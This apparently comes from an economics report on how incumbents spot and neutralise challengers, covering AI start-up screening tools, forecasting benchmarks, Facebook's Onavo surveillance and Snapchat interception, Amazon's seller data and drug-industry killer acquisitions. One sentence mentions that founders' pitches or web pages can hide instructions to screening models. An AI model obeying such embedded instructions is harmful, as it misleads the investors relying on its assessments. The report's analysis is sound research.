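Venture funds have tried AI on companies they had considered. In *DIALECTIC*, Bae, Malberg and colleagues (2026) built a system that collects facts about a start-up, writes arguments for and against investing, and then criticizes and improves those arguments. They tested it on 259 start-ups from the watchlists of five funds, and 25% of those start-ups went on to raise a Series A or later round. To avoid hindsight, they gave it only information from before the funds' decisions.

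Bae and colleagues, some of whom work at venture firms, report that the system matches the precision of human investors. The comparison is weak because the funds had invested in only six of the 259 start-ups, and two of those six succeeded. Across the whole ranking, the system's average precision on the test half was 0.24, compared with about 0.25 for a random ranking.

DealsFlow did somewhat better. Tang and Carson used it to score 142 of Sapphire's investments that were at least three years old, then checked whether it gave lower scores to those the fund later wrote off. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, DealsFlow reached 0.71, compared with 0.68 for a language model without its extra checks and 0.64 for a simple model based on the application form.

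They were unusually open about how such a test can mislead. The fund had not yet written off any of the 73 investments from the last two years, so a prediction based only on the year of investment would have scored 0.72 across the full portfolio. They therefore left out the newer investments. Their system also searched today's web, where successful companies leave more traces, an advantage a fund doesn't have when it looks at a new start-up. The system found outside support for 64% of the factual categories for companies that had more than doubled in value, against 38% for those the fund had written off.

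The clearest gain was in time. In a separate trial on 20 applications, DealsFlow cut analysts' work from 44.7 to 18.9 minutes per application, although 70% of its reports still needed a correction. With the same staff, an incumbent could therefore review more than twice as many start-ups, even if it judged them no more accurately.

### How AI compares with professional forecasters

In 2026, AI was about as good as the best human forecasters on questions with a clear answer within a few months, so its trouble with start-ups does not come from being poor at forecasting in general. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within what chance could produce. They had led by 1.25 points in the spring and by 20 in the second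 quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from its own benchmark. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasts to clients, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It argues that tournaments are limited in what they can show because they use short-term questions. It also reports that language models have not matched its forecasters in its client work, though it calls that a small sample.

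Good Judgment has a stake in the answer, but its point about short questions matters here because VCBench tests forecasts eight years ahead. Tournament forecasters are also told what to watch, whereas an incumbent has to work out which of thousands of start-ups to assess.

The best test on new ventures looked less far ahead. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), models predicted how 30 American technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would rank by the amount raised. All the projects started after the models' training data ended, so the results could not have been in that data. The leading models' predictions were much better than those of experienced managers who had the same information, so the models must have used it better. Thirty projects is a small sample, though, and a successful Kickstarter campaign is a much smaller achievement than displacing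 an incumbent.

### What works against detection

Start-ups can be hard to spot. *YC Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) covers 196 start-ups in Y Combinator's winter 2026 batch, 11 of which had disclosed figures such as revenue, contracts or users. A list of the 20 start-ups with the most Google mentions before the batch's application deadline included six of those 11. The other five sold to businesses in narrow fields and had little web presence. They may not have been trying to hide, and a start-up that deliberately stayed secret would be even harder to find.

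A start-up cannot stay completely hidden, because it has to recruit staff, find customers and raise money, sometimes by pitching to an incumbent's own venture arm. In Britain it also has to register at Companies House, which publishes its incorporation date and the names of its directors. DealsFlow already uses those records.

Founders can also mislead the software. Tang and Carson warn that language models tend to agree with the way a document presents itself, and that a pitch or web page can contain hidden instructions to the model. They built but did not test defences against such instructions. A founder who wants to avoid an incumbent's attention could describe the product as an add-on to the incumbent's own.

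The number of new firms and products makes the base-rate problem worse. Bae and colleagues cite official figures that put US business formations at 3.5 million in 2019 and 5.2 million in 2024. Product Hunt had 288,692 posts between 2019 and 2025. If the number of failing start-ups in the GPT-4o example doubled and the number of successes stayed the same, the share of correct flags would fall from 7.4% to 3.9%. Cheap AI coding tools make such an increase more likely. Lookalike products are a particular problem for text comparison because their descriptions resemble the real threat's.

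Investors have the same tools. Staff at two venture firms helped write *DIALECTIC*, Sapphire uses DealsFlow on its own applications, and the statistical model that nearly matched GPT-4o on VCBench runs on a laptop in under two minutes. If these tools flag the same startups to investors, the incumbent can no longer buy them at a discount.

Investors also know things about funding that an incumbent may not. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Isolated Investor*, found that 77% of the investors in new rounds had either backed the start-up before or invested alongside someone who had. They had language models play these investors and exchange views on a start-up, which made the models' top ten picks about 25% more accurate. Funds in such a network can tell one another about promising start-ups. If AI also helps them back a start-up sooner, that start-up will have more money by the time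 an incumbent tries to buy or copy it.

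## What have incumbents done with private data about rivals?

The detection systems in the last section worked mostly from public information. Facebook, now called Meta, had better data for several years because it could see which apps millions of people used on their phones. Lawsuits and a parliamentary inquiry have since made many of its internal emails public, so this is the best-documented case of an incumbent using private data to watch for challengers. Facebook's opponents selected most of these documents, and its deputy general counsel complained that one leaked set omitted important context.

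### What Facebook knew without surveillance

Facebook tracked challengers closely before it owned any special tool for doing so. In February 2011 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, emailed colleagues that Instagram, a photo-sharing app launched four months earlier, already had 2 million users and that they needed to track it. The email is one of many in the Federal Trade Commission's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2021), which accuses the company of buying rivals to protect a monopoly.

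Facebook first tried to build its own photo app, but progress was slow, and a year later Zuckerberg suggested buying Instagram. The finance chief, David Ebersman, objected that another start-up would spring up in its place. Zuckerberg replied that people interact online in a limited number of ways, and that once an app had won one of them, newcomers would struggle to displace it while it kept running. Buying Instagram would therefore give Facebook a year or more to build the same features into its own products. In March 2012, Instagram's co-founder told Zuckerberg that he would either raise money or sell at $500 million, and a month later Facebook paid $1 billion.

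Zuckerberg's reply is the strongest argument anyone at Facebook made for the fourth link of the chain, that acting against one challenger holds back the others. The argument depends on network effects, which make an app more useful as more people join, and on there being only so many good ideas for social apps.

WhatsApp worried Facebook just as early. In April 2012 Zuckerberg wrote that WhatsApp sent more than twice as many mobile messages a day as Facebook did and was growing about three times as fast. He would have paid $1 billion for it. Facebook first approached WhatsApp that November. On 2 January 2013 WhatsApp announced on Twitter that it had handled 18 billion messages on New Year's Eve. Computer Weekly's *Facebook undermined rivals in bid to dominate global messaging* reports that the announcement alarmed Facebook's executives again.

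They responded within days by banning messaging apps from advertising on Facebook. In this case they had some private knowledge, because Facebook sold the advertising. A manager had warned in December 2012 that the Chinese app WeChat had spent more than $500,000 on Facebook advertisements to win new users, and that its spending was accelerating. Two weeks after the ban, Twitter launched Vine, an app for six-second videos. The same day, a Facebook vice-president proposed ending Vine's access to information about users' friends, and Zuckerberg agreed. Vine's launch was public, so Facebook needed no early warning to cut it off.

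### Onavo

Onavo, an Israeli company founded in 2010, made apps that helped people use less mobile data. It also offered a virtual private network, or VPN, which is supposed to make browsing more private by sending a phone's internet traffic through the VPN company's servers. The company can see which services each phone contacts and how often, even when it can't read the messages. With data from enough phones, it can estimate how many people use an app and how much time they spend on it.

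Facebook used Onavo's figures before it owned the company. *Disinformation and 'fake news'*, the 2019 report of a House of Commons committee, reproduces slides dated 26 April 2013 that compare the reach of Vine, Twitter, Path and Tumblr. Other charts from that month show 8.2 billion messages a day on WhatsApp and 3.5 billion on Facebook's mobile Messenger. Facebook also learned that people used a competitor's messaging app more than its own in countries where the two apps had equal reach. Its staff concluded that Messenger needed to be faster and more reliable.

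At that point other firms could buy the same data, as BuzzFeed News pointed out when the committee released the charts. Facebook bought Onavo in October 2013 for a reported $100 million to $120 million. Within days, according to the FTC, Onavo's business customers learned that they would lose access in six days. Section 2 found that a signal gives an incumbent no discount if everyone has it, and Facebook avoided that problem by ending other firms' access to Onavo's data.

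Facebook had done something similar in 2010 with Octazen, a small company whose software Facebook and its competitors used to import users' address books. One executive had argued that spending a few million might slow some competitors for a quarter or so. Facebook ended everyone else's access as soon as the acquisition closed.

After buying Onavo, Facebook produced "Early Bird" reports for its executives on apps whose growth stood out. In February 2014 it agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion, which rose to about $22 billion by closing because Facebook's shares had gone up. Zuckerberg had wanted to buy WhatsApp 18 months before Facebook bought Onavo, so Onavo can't have brought it to Facebook's attention, but it did give him a more exact measure of the threat. It didn't get him a low price, as the agreed price was 19 times what he had been willing to pay in April 2012. WhatsApp had 450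 million monthly users and was adding a million a day when the deal was agreed, so its owners probably didn't need Facebook's data to know its value.

A better candidate for early detection is tbh, a polling app popular with teenagers that reached 2.5 million daily users within nine weeks of launch. Facebook bought it in 2017, reportedly after spotting it in Onavo's data, and later shut it down. The FTC covers tbh in a single paragraph and doesn't show that it would have become a rival. An app growing that fast also climbs the app stores' public rankings, so Onavo's data may have alerted Facebook only weeks earlier than the rankings would have.

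### Houseparty and Snapchat

The warning system also flagged Houseparty, a group video chat app. *The New Copycats*, an August 2017 Wall Street Journal story carried by Fox Business, reported that Facebook was planning a similar app called Bonfire. Houseparty's founders had refused an offer from Facebook. According to the House Judiciary Subcommittee on Antitrust's *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets*, Facebook then announced that Messenger would become a "virtual living room", a phrase close to Houseparty's slogan, and Houseparty's active users fell by half between 2017 and 2018. Apps popular with teenagers often lose users anyway, so the copying may not have caused the drop. Epic Games bought Houseparty in 2019.

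Snapchat was harder to monitor. Onavo could show how much people used the app but not what they did inside it, because Snapchat encrypted the usage reports it sent to its own servers. According to a letter from advertisers' lawyers to the judge in *Klein v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023), Zuckerberg asked three senior Facebook executives in June 2016 how to get reliable figures on Snapchat, and within hours they set up a task force. A project manager named the work "Ghostbusters", presumably after Snapchat's ghost logo.

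Facebook's team built kits that paid volunteers installed on their phones. The kits used a man-in-the-middle approach, intercepting reports between Snapchat's app and its server so that Facebook could decrypt and read them. In November 2016 the team told Zuckerberg that it could measure detailed activity within the app, and it later did the same to YouTube and Amazon.

The advertisers' lawyers call this criminal wiretapping. Their letter quotes Facebook's emails at length, but it is one side's argument, written to request three more hours to question Zuckerberg.

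The timing limits what the interception can explain. Instagram released its copy of Stories, Snapchat's best-known feature, in August 2016, three months before the team reported its success to Zuckerberg. Copying the feature didn't require private data, since anyone could see it by opening Snapchat. Private data was more useful afterwards, when it let Facebook tell that its copy was working. According to the Benton Institute's summary, *Facebook's Onavo Gives Social-Media Firm Inside Peek at Rivals' Users* (2017), Facebook's staff saw Snapchat's growth slow down late in 2016, months before Snap told the public, including its future shareholders.

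Facebook's data on other companies' apps depended on Apple, because many of the people it came from owned iPhones. Apple removed Onavo from its app store in August 2018. In January 2019 it blocked a "Facebook Research" app that paid people aged 13 to 25 up to $20 a month in gift cards for data on their phone activity. Facebook closed Onavo that year.

A company that owns the operating system doesn't face this risk. The Information, a technology news site, reported in July 2020 that Google employees could see how people used rival apps on Android phones, and had drawn on this data when planning a competitor to TikTok in India. Google confirmed that it had such data but said that the programme was public and that other developers could get similar figures. This evidence is much weaker than the Facebook documents.

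### The court case

The FTC sued Facebook in December 2020, although it had earlier cleared the company's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The agency argued that Facebook had a monopoly in "personal social networking" (apps for keeping up with friends and family) and had kept it by buying challengers and cutting others off from its platform.

Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in the FTC's monopoly case on 18 November 2025, after a six-week trial. The outcome in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) depends on whether Meta has a monopoly today, because the law the FTC used lets it stop only present or imminent violations. Boasberg found that TikTok and YouTube compete with Facebook and Instagram, which leaves Meta with about 30% of the time people spend on these apps. The FTC's own expert put Meta's share at 54% with YouTube excluded, which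 is still below what courts usually require to find a monopoly.

Boasberg accepted that personal social networking may have been a separate market when Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp, but he did not decide whether the purchases had harmed competition. Meta's victory is therefore weak evidence that its monitoring and acquisitions were harmless, and a ruling for the FTC would not have shown that private data was decisive.

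The FTC has appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington, and business groups have filed briefs supporting Meta (Law360, *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*). The appeal was still pending in early October 2026, when the FTC again urged the court to revive the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

### TikTok

TikTok, the app that contributed most to the FTC's defeat, is also the best evidence against the idea that watching rivals protects an incumbent. It arrived in the United States in 2018, when Facebook still had both Onavo and its interception programme. Facebook responded quickly with a short-video app called Lasso, released that November, but few people used it and Facebook closed it in July 2020.

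Meta also measured TikTok's effect on its apps early. In 2019, before TikTok was widely used in the United States, Meta estimated that it accounted for almost a quarter of Instagram's year-on-year loss of user time. By 2021, Meta estimated that Facebook users who had installed TikTok were spending 17% to 26% less time on Facebook than they otherwise would. Yet Meta did not add Reels, its more successful copy of TikTok, to Instagram until 2020 or to Facebook until 2021. At the start of 2025, more than 170 million Americans were using TikTok each month.

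India's 2020 ban on TikTok shows how much time the app was taking from Instagram. Nine months after the ban, Indians were spending 150% more time on Instagram. The rise was about 25% in a weighted average of other countries, chosen to match India's earlier pattern of use.

Knowing about TikTok early didn't give Facebook an easy response. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was a large Chinese company that needed neither Facebook's money nor its list of users' friends, so buying TikTok or cutting off its access to that list were poor options. TikTok also avoided the barrier Zuckerberg had relied on in 2012, because it chose videos by predicting what each viewer would like, and a new user could enjoy it without having any friends there. Facebook could use Onavo to measure the hours people spent on TikTok, but it still had to rebuild its apps around strangers' videos to compete.

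Reels did work in one sense, since Americans now spend most of their Instagram time watching it, and Boasberg thought it had probably won back some time from TikTok. Snapchat also survived years of surveillance and copying, and still competes with Meta. Facebook thus had more success with the rivals it bought, which are still part of Meta, than with those it only watched and copied.

### Amazon and its sellers

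Amazon has a different kind of private data. It sells its own goods on its marketplace in competition with independent sellers, and it can see each seller's orders, revenue and visitors.

In April 2020 The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon employees had used private data about sellers on its site to develop products for Amazon's own brands. Amazon's rules barred them from looking up a single seller's figures but let them see totals for a product with more than one seller. The newspaper's main example was a car-boot organizer. A small company called Fortem made nearly all the sales, so the total was close to Fortem's own figure. Amazon said it prohibited using individual sellers' private data to choose its own products, and it opened an internal investigation.

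The European Commission began investigating Amazon in 2019. In November 2020 it reached the preliminary view that Amazon fed sellers' private data into the automated systems that guided its retail decisions, such as which products to stock and how to price them. It closed the case in December 2022 without a fine or a finding that Amazon had broken the law. In return, Amazon promised that for five years neither its employees nor its software would use independent sellers' non-public data to compete with them.

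The EU's Digital Markets Act has since made a similar promise compulsory for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Since March 2024 they have been barred from competing with their business customers by using non-public data those customers generate on the platform. The first gatekeepers were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

The rule would cover WeChat's advertising spending on Facebook, but it probably wouldn't cover the data Onavo collected on Snapchat, because Snapchat was not an Onavo customer and the data came from phone users who had installed its VPN.

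Copying a seller's car-boot organizer also doesn't protect Amazon from a competing marketplace. The seller may lose its business, but it was never going to displace Amazon. Seller data would entrench Amazon only if it revealed which sellers were building a following outside Amazon's shop, and sales inside the shop are a poor guide to that.

### When a ban on using the data helps

*Insider Imitation*, by the economists Erik Madsen and Nikhil Vellodi, models this kind of copying. A seller decides whether to develop a new product, knowing that the platform may copy it. A platform that can see sales copies only the products that sell well, which takes away the profits that made the risk worthwhile. If a regulator bans the platform from using the data, it has to decide without knowing which products sell, and it may copy either nothing or everything.

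A small example shows why both can happen. Suppose a product costs the seller 5 to develop, and the platform can spend 4 to copy it and take half its profit. In an experimental category, one product in ten earns 50 and the rest earn 2. In an incremental category, half the products earn 12 and half earn 6.

| Category | Seller expects if the platform can use the data | Seller expects under a ban |
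|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 4.3 (platform copies only the hits) | 6.8 (platform copies nothing) |
| Incremental | 6.0 (platform copies only the better half) | 4.5 (platform copies everything) |

In the experimental category, copying a product at random gains the platform only 3.4 on average, less than the cost of copying, so the ban stops the copying and the seller goes ahead. In the incremental category, copying at random gains 4.5, so the platform copies every product, including the weak ones it would have left alone without the ban, and the seller gives up. Madsen and Vellodi conclude more generally that a ban encourages innovation where a product might be a very large success, and can discourage it where the possible gains are modest.

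A delay can work better than a permanent ban in the second case. If the platform could use sales data only after the first tenth of a product's life, it would do better by waiting than by copying everything at once, and the seller in the incremental category would expect to earn 6.3. The seller in the experimental category would expect about 4.6, still too little to cover the cost of development.

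Lower engineering costs would change the result more than any rule on data. If AI cut the cost of a copy to below 1, the platform, like the incumbent in section 2, would copy every product without needing a signal. Sellers would then expect to earn 3.4 and 4.5 from the two kinds of product and would develop neither, so a ban on using private data would not protect them.

### Data or analysis

The analysis in these cases was simple enough that an analyst with a spreadsheet could have done most of it. Facebook counted users, messages and minutes, and looked for apps that were growing unusually fast. Amazon's employees looked at sales totals. Getting the data was harder, and Facebook paid more than $100 million, built interception software and risked its standing with Apple to do it. A better AI model could not have read Snapchat's encrypted reports without the kits on volunteers' phones.

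Private data mattered more than clever analysis, but less than the purchases suggest. Facebook spotted Instagram and WhatsApp from figures that the two companies published themselves. Its private data gave it a lead of perhaps weeks on tbh and months on Snapchat's slowdown. How it used that lead depended on its money and on the hundreds of millions of people who already used its apps. Lasso failed as a separate app that people had to install, while Stories and Reels succeeded inside Instagram, where Facebook put them in front of existing users.

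AI would probably have helped Facebook most with the small apps. Its executives could follow a dozen rivals by reading reports, but they could not have looked into every app with 50,000 enthusiastic users. Facebook could have used a language model to read the reviews of each one, try the product and judge whether it might grow into a social network. But it would have had to act on these judgments early, and the start-up tests showed that most such judgments are wrong at that stage.

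## Do drug companies buy competing projects to shut them down?

In the early 2000s the drug company Questcor had a monopoly on one kind of hormone treatment. Its product, Acthar, treats rare and serious conditions such as infantile spasms. Development of a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, for the American market began in the mid-2000s. Questcor bought the American rights to Synacthen in 2013 and did not develop it. The FTC later sued, arguing that Questcor had "thwarted a nascent challenge to its Acthar monopoly".

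Questcor needed no special software to notice Synacthen. Drug developers leave a public trail of patents, trial registrations and conference papers, and commercial databases such as Pharmaprojects collect it. A new diabetes drug takes about 14 years from the start of development to approval, so an incumbent can often see a rival a decade before it reaches the market. Researchers can therefore use the industry to study what incumbents do when early detection is fairly easy, and can follow a project after its sale to see whether the new owner kept working on it. They see less of the laboratory work before human trials, and companies usually keep the terms of licences and research partnerships secret.

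### Before and after the purchase

Cunningham and colleagues followed 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. About 22% of the projects were acquired when another company bought their developer. Just under a quarter of those overlapped with the buyer's own work, meaning that the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same disease in the same way, for example by blocking calcium channels to lower blood pressure.

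Companies rarely announce that they have ended a project, so the researchers checked whether the database recorded any development activity each year, such as a new trial or patent application. Most drug projects fail whoever owns them, so counting the projects with no activity after a purchase would be weak evidence that buyers shut them down. Comparing overlapping projects with others only after the purchase could also mislead, because buyers might choose weaker projects in their own field.

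The researchers therefore compared changes in project activity. Suppose the share of projects with activity falls from 20% to 12% after a purchase by an overlapping buyer, and from 20% to 16% after a purchase by a buyer with nothing similar. The second group is the control group, so its 4-point fall is the effect of a change of owner alone. The other 4 points of the first group's fall are the effect of overlap. This works only if activity in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the overlap. Cunningham and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the three years before the purchase, which makes this assumption more plausible.

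Projects that nobody bought had a 19.9% chance of showing activity in a given year. After adjustment, the chance was 17.5% for acquired projects that didn't overlap with the buyer's own and 13.4% for those that did. Overlapping projects were 4.1 percentage points, or 23.4%, less likely to continue than other acquired projects. The standard error of that gap is 1.9 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice as large.

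Nearly all of the difference came from projects that stopped immediately after the purchase and never restarted. Among projects with at least some activity after the purchase, overlap made no significant difference, so the buyers were ending projects, not just slowing them down.

The fall was concentrated in markets where few existing drugs treated the disease in the same way. Overlapping projects in those markets were 36% less likely to continue than other acquired projects. The researchers found no significant fall in more crowded markets. Both results fit the theory in section 2.

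The theory also predicts that buyers will shut down more projects when their own drug's patent has many years left, since a drug near the end of its patent will soon lose its profits to cheap generic copies anyway. Cunningham and colleagues found this pattern too, but in a small sample, and the size of the effect depended heavily on how they adjusted for the age of the projects.

### Deals just below the limit

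The American limit for reporting a merger was $50 million in 2000, but deals of up to $200 million needed no report if one of the companies was small enough. Both limits rise each year with the size of the economy. Young drug companies are usually small enough to qualify, so the higher limit usually applies to them.

The overlapping purchases mentioned in section 2 bunch just below that higher limit, while other purchases don't bunch. By 2017, companies had discontinued 94.6% of the projects from deals up to 5% below the limit and launched 1.8%. For deals up to 5% above it, they had discontinued 83.3% and launched 9.1%. The same comparison around a made-up limit of $150 million showed no significant differences.

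The launch figures are probably based on few drugs, since one launch in 56 projects would give 1.8% and six in 66 would give 9.1%. The bunching is still the best evidence of intent in the study. A company that wanted to remove a competitor would have reason to keep the price just under the limit, while one that only wanted a promising drug would have little. In 2009 the FTC challenged the heart-device maker Thoratec's proposed $282 million purchase of HeartWare, which the agency considered the only company able to threaten Thoratec's monopoly.

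### How many were killer acquisitions

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the number of killer acquisitions from average development rates, without identifying individual cases. They assumed that some overlapping purchases were killer acquisitions, with no chance of further development, and that the rest continued at the same 17.5% rate as other acquired projects. Under these assumptions, 23.4% of the overlapping purchases must have been killer acquisitions to bring their average down to 13.4%. Overlapping projects made up 22.7% of all acquired projects, so killer acquisitions made up 5.3% of the total, or about 46 a year. If the rest would have continued at the 19.9% rate of projects that nobody bought, the share rises to 7.4%, or about 63 a year.

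The researchers call these estimates conservative because a buyer with a similar drug may be better at developing the new one, which would hide some of the deliberate shutdowns. But if buyers with similar drugs stop more projects than other buyers do for reasons other than avoiding competition, the estimates are too high.

They tested several such reasons:

- A buyer might keep the best of several acquired projects and drop the rest, but the effect was larger when the target had only one project.
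- It might want the technology, but its later drugs were no more chemically similar to the acquired one than its earlier drugs.
- It might want the scientists, but only 22% of the target's inventors moved to the buyer, and those who did filed 30% fewer patents than before.
- It might be buying failing projects cheaply, but overlapping projects had not slowed down before the sale and did not sell for less.

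EI's *"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, an article from a consultancy that works on competition cases, raises an objection that these tests don't settle. A company that already has a similar drug may recognize sooner that the new one will fail, so it might stop more projects early and still launch as many drugs. The article also notes that drugs that work differently can compete, as different kinds of antidepressant do, while a pill and an injection that work the same way may suit different patients. It calls the evidence strongly suggestive but not definitive.

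However, expertise alone doesn't easily explain the full pattern. A knowledgeable buyer should spot a failing drug as readily in a crowded market as in an empty one, yet the extra terminations appeared mainly where the buyer had more to protect. Expertise also doesn't explain the bunching below the reporting limit.

Even if drug companies do buy competing projects to shut them down, Cunningham and colleagues call the overall effect on welfare ambiguous. Patients lose when fewer drugs reach the market and the remaining ones cost more. But the prospect of a sale might encourage founders to start more projects, if buyers pay them more than the projects would earn independently. It might also encourage them to develop close imitations of existing drugs, because incumbents would pay to remove those. The researchers doubt that allowing killer acquisitions is the best way to encourage invention.

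### What the 37% means

A later study for the European Commission, led by the consultancy Lear, examined drug-industry deals from 2014 to 2018 (Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues, 2024, *Ex-post evaluation*). It included licences and research partnerships as well as company purchases, because a company can also stop a rival drug by licensing it. The researchers used public information to narrow down the deals.

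| Deals that remained | Number |
|---|---|
| All deals found | 6,315 |
| Public information showed which drugs the deal covered | 3,193 |
| The deal brought together closely overlapping drugs | 240 |
| Work on at least one overlapping drug then stopped | 183 |
| No clear technical or safety reason for stopping | 92 |
| Still deserved scrutiny after individual checks | 89 |

The study's best-known figure, 37%, comes from dividing 89 deals by the 240 that overlapped. *Overview of the Lear Report and the DG-Comp Workshop* (2025), a memo by the law firm Paul Weiss, applies it to "all transactions in the pharmaceutical space", which makes the problem look more than ten times as common as it was. The 89 deals are about 2.8% of those with enough information and 1.4% of all deals found. Only 17 of the 89, or 3.4 a year, were mergers or acquisitions.

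Buccirossi and colleagues found no clear innocent reason in public data for stopping the projects in the 89 deals, but that doesn't prove the deals were killer acquisitions. They conclude that such data usually can't confirm or rule out a killer acquisition, because the evidence of motive is in companies' internal documents. They also didn't use a control group to estimate how many of these projects would have stopped without a deal. But they could have missed some killer acquisitions, because they left out laboratory-stage work, long delays and drugs that treat the same disease in different ways.

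The study also tested whether software could pick out the suspicious deals. It used LASSO, a statistical method that selects the few features that best predict an outcome, on data such as the stage of each drug and the number of competitors. LASSO flagged 53 discontinued projects in 19 deals. Experts checked these by hand and found the evidence no more conclusive than for projects LASSO had not flagged. In three of the deals the wider analysis had treated as suspicious, the drug was still in development. LASSO is far simpler than a modern language model, but a better model would still lack the internal documents.

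The researchers reviewed five large mergers that the Commission had approved, three of them with conditions. After each merger, work on at least one overlapping drug stopped, although the Commission had seen confidential documents. For example, Johnson & Johnson was developing an insomnia drug with a partner, Minerva, when it bought Actelion, which had a similar drug. The Commission limited Johnson & Johnson's influence over the company that took on Actelion's drug. Minerva later withdrew from the partnership, and Johnson & Johnson redirected its own drug to depression with insomnia symptoms. The researchers think stricter conditions might have made a launch more likely, but they support the Commission's decisions to intervene.

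### Evidence from diabetes drugs

Most purchases of diabetes projects don't resemble Questcor's purchase of Synacthen. Malek, Newham and colleagues (*Acquiring R&D projects*, 2024) traced 1,860 projects between 1997 and 2017 and found 186 changes of ownership. In 56% of these, the project had not yet reached human trials. The market leaders, each with at least a tenth of diabetes sales, made only 3% of the purchases. Most deals were between small companies or companies with no drug on sale. Buyers favoured novel, risky projects, which made up 55% of the projects sold but 39% of those not sold.

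The leaders' small share suggests that they were not systematically buying future rivals, even though they could see those rivals. But Malek and colleagues left out mergers between large drug companies, and a leader needs to buy only one dangerous rival to protect its market.

In *Are M&As Spurring or Stifling Innovation?*, three of the same researchers (Malek, Seldeslachts and Veugelers, 2025) compared 144 acquired projects with projects that were never acquired. Acquired projects were more likely to stop and less likely to advance or produce new patents. Results were worst when the buyer had never worked on diabetes. Such a buyer had no diabetes drug to protect, so it probably wasn't trying to kill a rival.

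Results were best when the buyer already sold a diabetes drug and had a project that worked in the same way and used similar technology. The acquired projects in these deals were less likely to stop than projects that were never sold, and both companies' projects led to more patents. Malek and colleagues think the companies were combining their knowledge.

The diabetes results are good evidence that companies don't necessarily shut down acquired projects that overlap with their own research. This seems to contradict Cunningham and colleagues, but in only two cases did an acquired project work in the same way as a drug the buyer already sold. The results are therefore very weak evidence about what a company does with a challenger to a product that already makes it money.

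### More launches after acquisitions

The evidence most favourable to acquisitions comes from Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that advises litigants and merging companies. *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions on pharmaceutical innovation* (Al-Chanati, Cattivelli and colleagues, 2025) covers 33,099 projects begun between 1995 and 2024. In the United States, companies launched 7.7% of the acquired projects and 3.9% of the others. Adjusting for drug type, starting year and similar factors cut the gap from 3.8 percentage points to about 2.

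A project must survive long enough for someone to buy it, so the acquired group leaves out many of the earliest failures. The adjustment doesn't remove this advantage because it doesn't account for how far a project had progressed. The researchers also found an acquisition for only 3.5% of their projects, compared with 22% in the older sample, so their comparison group may include some projects that were acquired.

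In the better test by Al-Chanati and colleagues, projects from small companies reached the market 9.2% of the time when the buyer had launched a drug before and 3.3% when it had not. Launched drugs that had won a faster review from American regulators, usually because they promised a large improvement, made up 6.0% of all the projects experienced companies bought and 1.2% of those inexperienced companies bought. Experienced companies have the money for large trials and the knowledge to win approval, which many young companies lack. They may also be better at choosing promising projects, as Al-Chanati and colleagues acknowledge. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked separately at projects bought within three years of starting, when success is harder to predict, and still found more launches under experienced buyers.

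### How both results can be true

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether buyers with overlapping products stop more projects than other buyers. Al-Chanati and colleagues mainly asked whether acquired projects do better than those nobody bought, and whether the buyer's experience matters. Their comparison averages over acquired projects, so it can miss a small number that buyers shut down to avoid competition.

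Acquisitions can look good on average even if some of them remove competitors. If buyers acquired 100 projects, shut down five and launched 8.1% of the other 95, there would be 7.7 launches, as in the Cornerstone data. Without any acquisitions, there would have been 3.9.

Outcomes also depend on how far along a project is when it is bought. Malek and colleagues found poor results for early purchases, but projects bought in the last phase of trials were more likely than comparable ones to reach the market. An average over all acquisitions combines purchases of nearly finished drugs that the buyer intends to sell with purchases of many uncertain projects.

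The number of drugs lost to killer acquisitions may be small. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that about 13 more projects a year would stay in development if companies stopped buying projects that overlap with their own. If 3.9% of these launched, the rate for projects that nobody bought, patients would gain about one drug every two years, though projects that attract buyers may be more likely to launch. The losses would fall mostly on markets with little competition, where one more drug can lower prices substantially.

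### Calling in small deals

The European Union's merger notification thresholds are based on turnover, but a young drug company may have a valuable project and no sales. Many purchases of such companies therefore escape automatic review.

Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets member states refer smaller deals to the Commission. For a time, the Commission accepted referrals even from countries that had no power to review the deal themselves. The EU's Court of Justice ended this in September 2024, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of the cancer-test developer Grail. A country can now refer a deal only if its own law lets it review the deal or if, like Luxembourg, it has no merger control.

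This makes national call-in powers more important. They let an authority demand a review of a deal below the usual threshold when it sees a risk to competition. By November 2024, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden had them, as did Norway and Iceland outside the EU. Paul Weiss reports that Italy referred Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for managing AI computing, so the powers have already been used outside the drug industry.

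The incumbent in section 2 could profit from buying fifty unproven start-ups because no authority would review the deals. Call-in powers make that strategy riskier, but an authority first has to learn of the deal and then decide whether a company with a 2% chance of success matters. It therefore has to make the same kind of prediction as the incumbent, with less knowledge of the market. Buccirossi and colleagues suggest a register in which larger companies would list their drug deals and any later plans to stop a project. The register would also cover exclusive licences, which merger review misses.

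### From drugs to AI

Evidence from the drug industry suggests that incumbents don't need private knowledge to buy rivals and close them down. Anyone could buy the databases that researchers used. Buyers whose own projects overlapped with the ones they bought also paid about the same as other buyers, which fits the argument in section 2 that buyers get no discount from information everyone has. If AI made software start-ups as visible as drug projects, some incumbents in markets with little competition would probably use that information to remove challengers.

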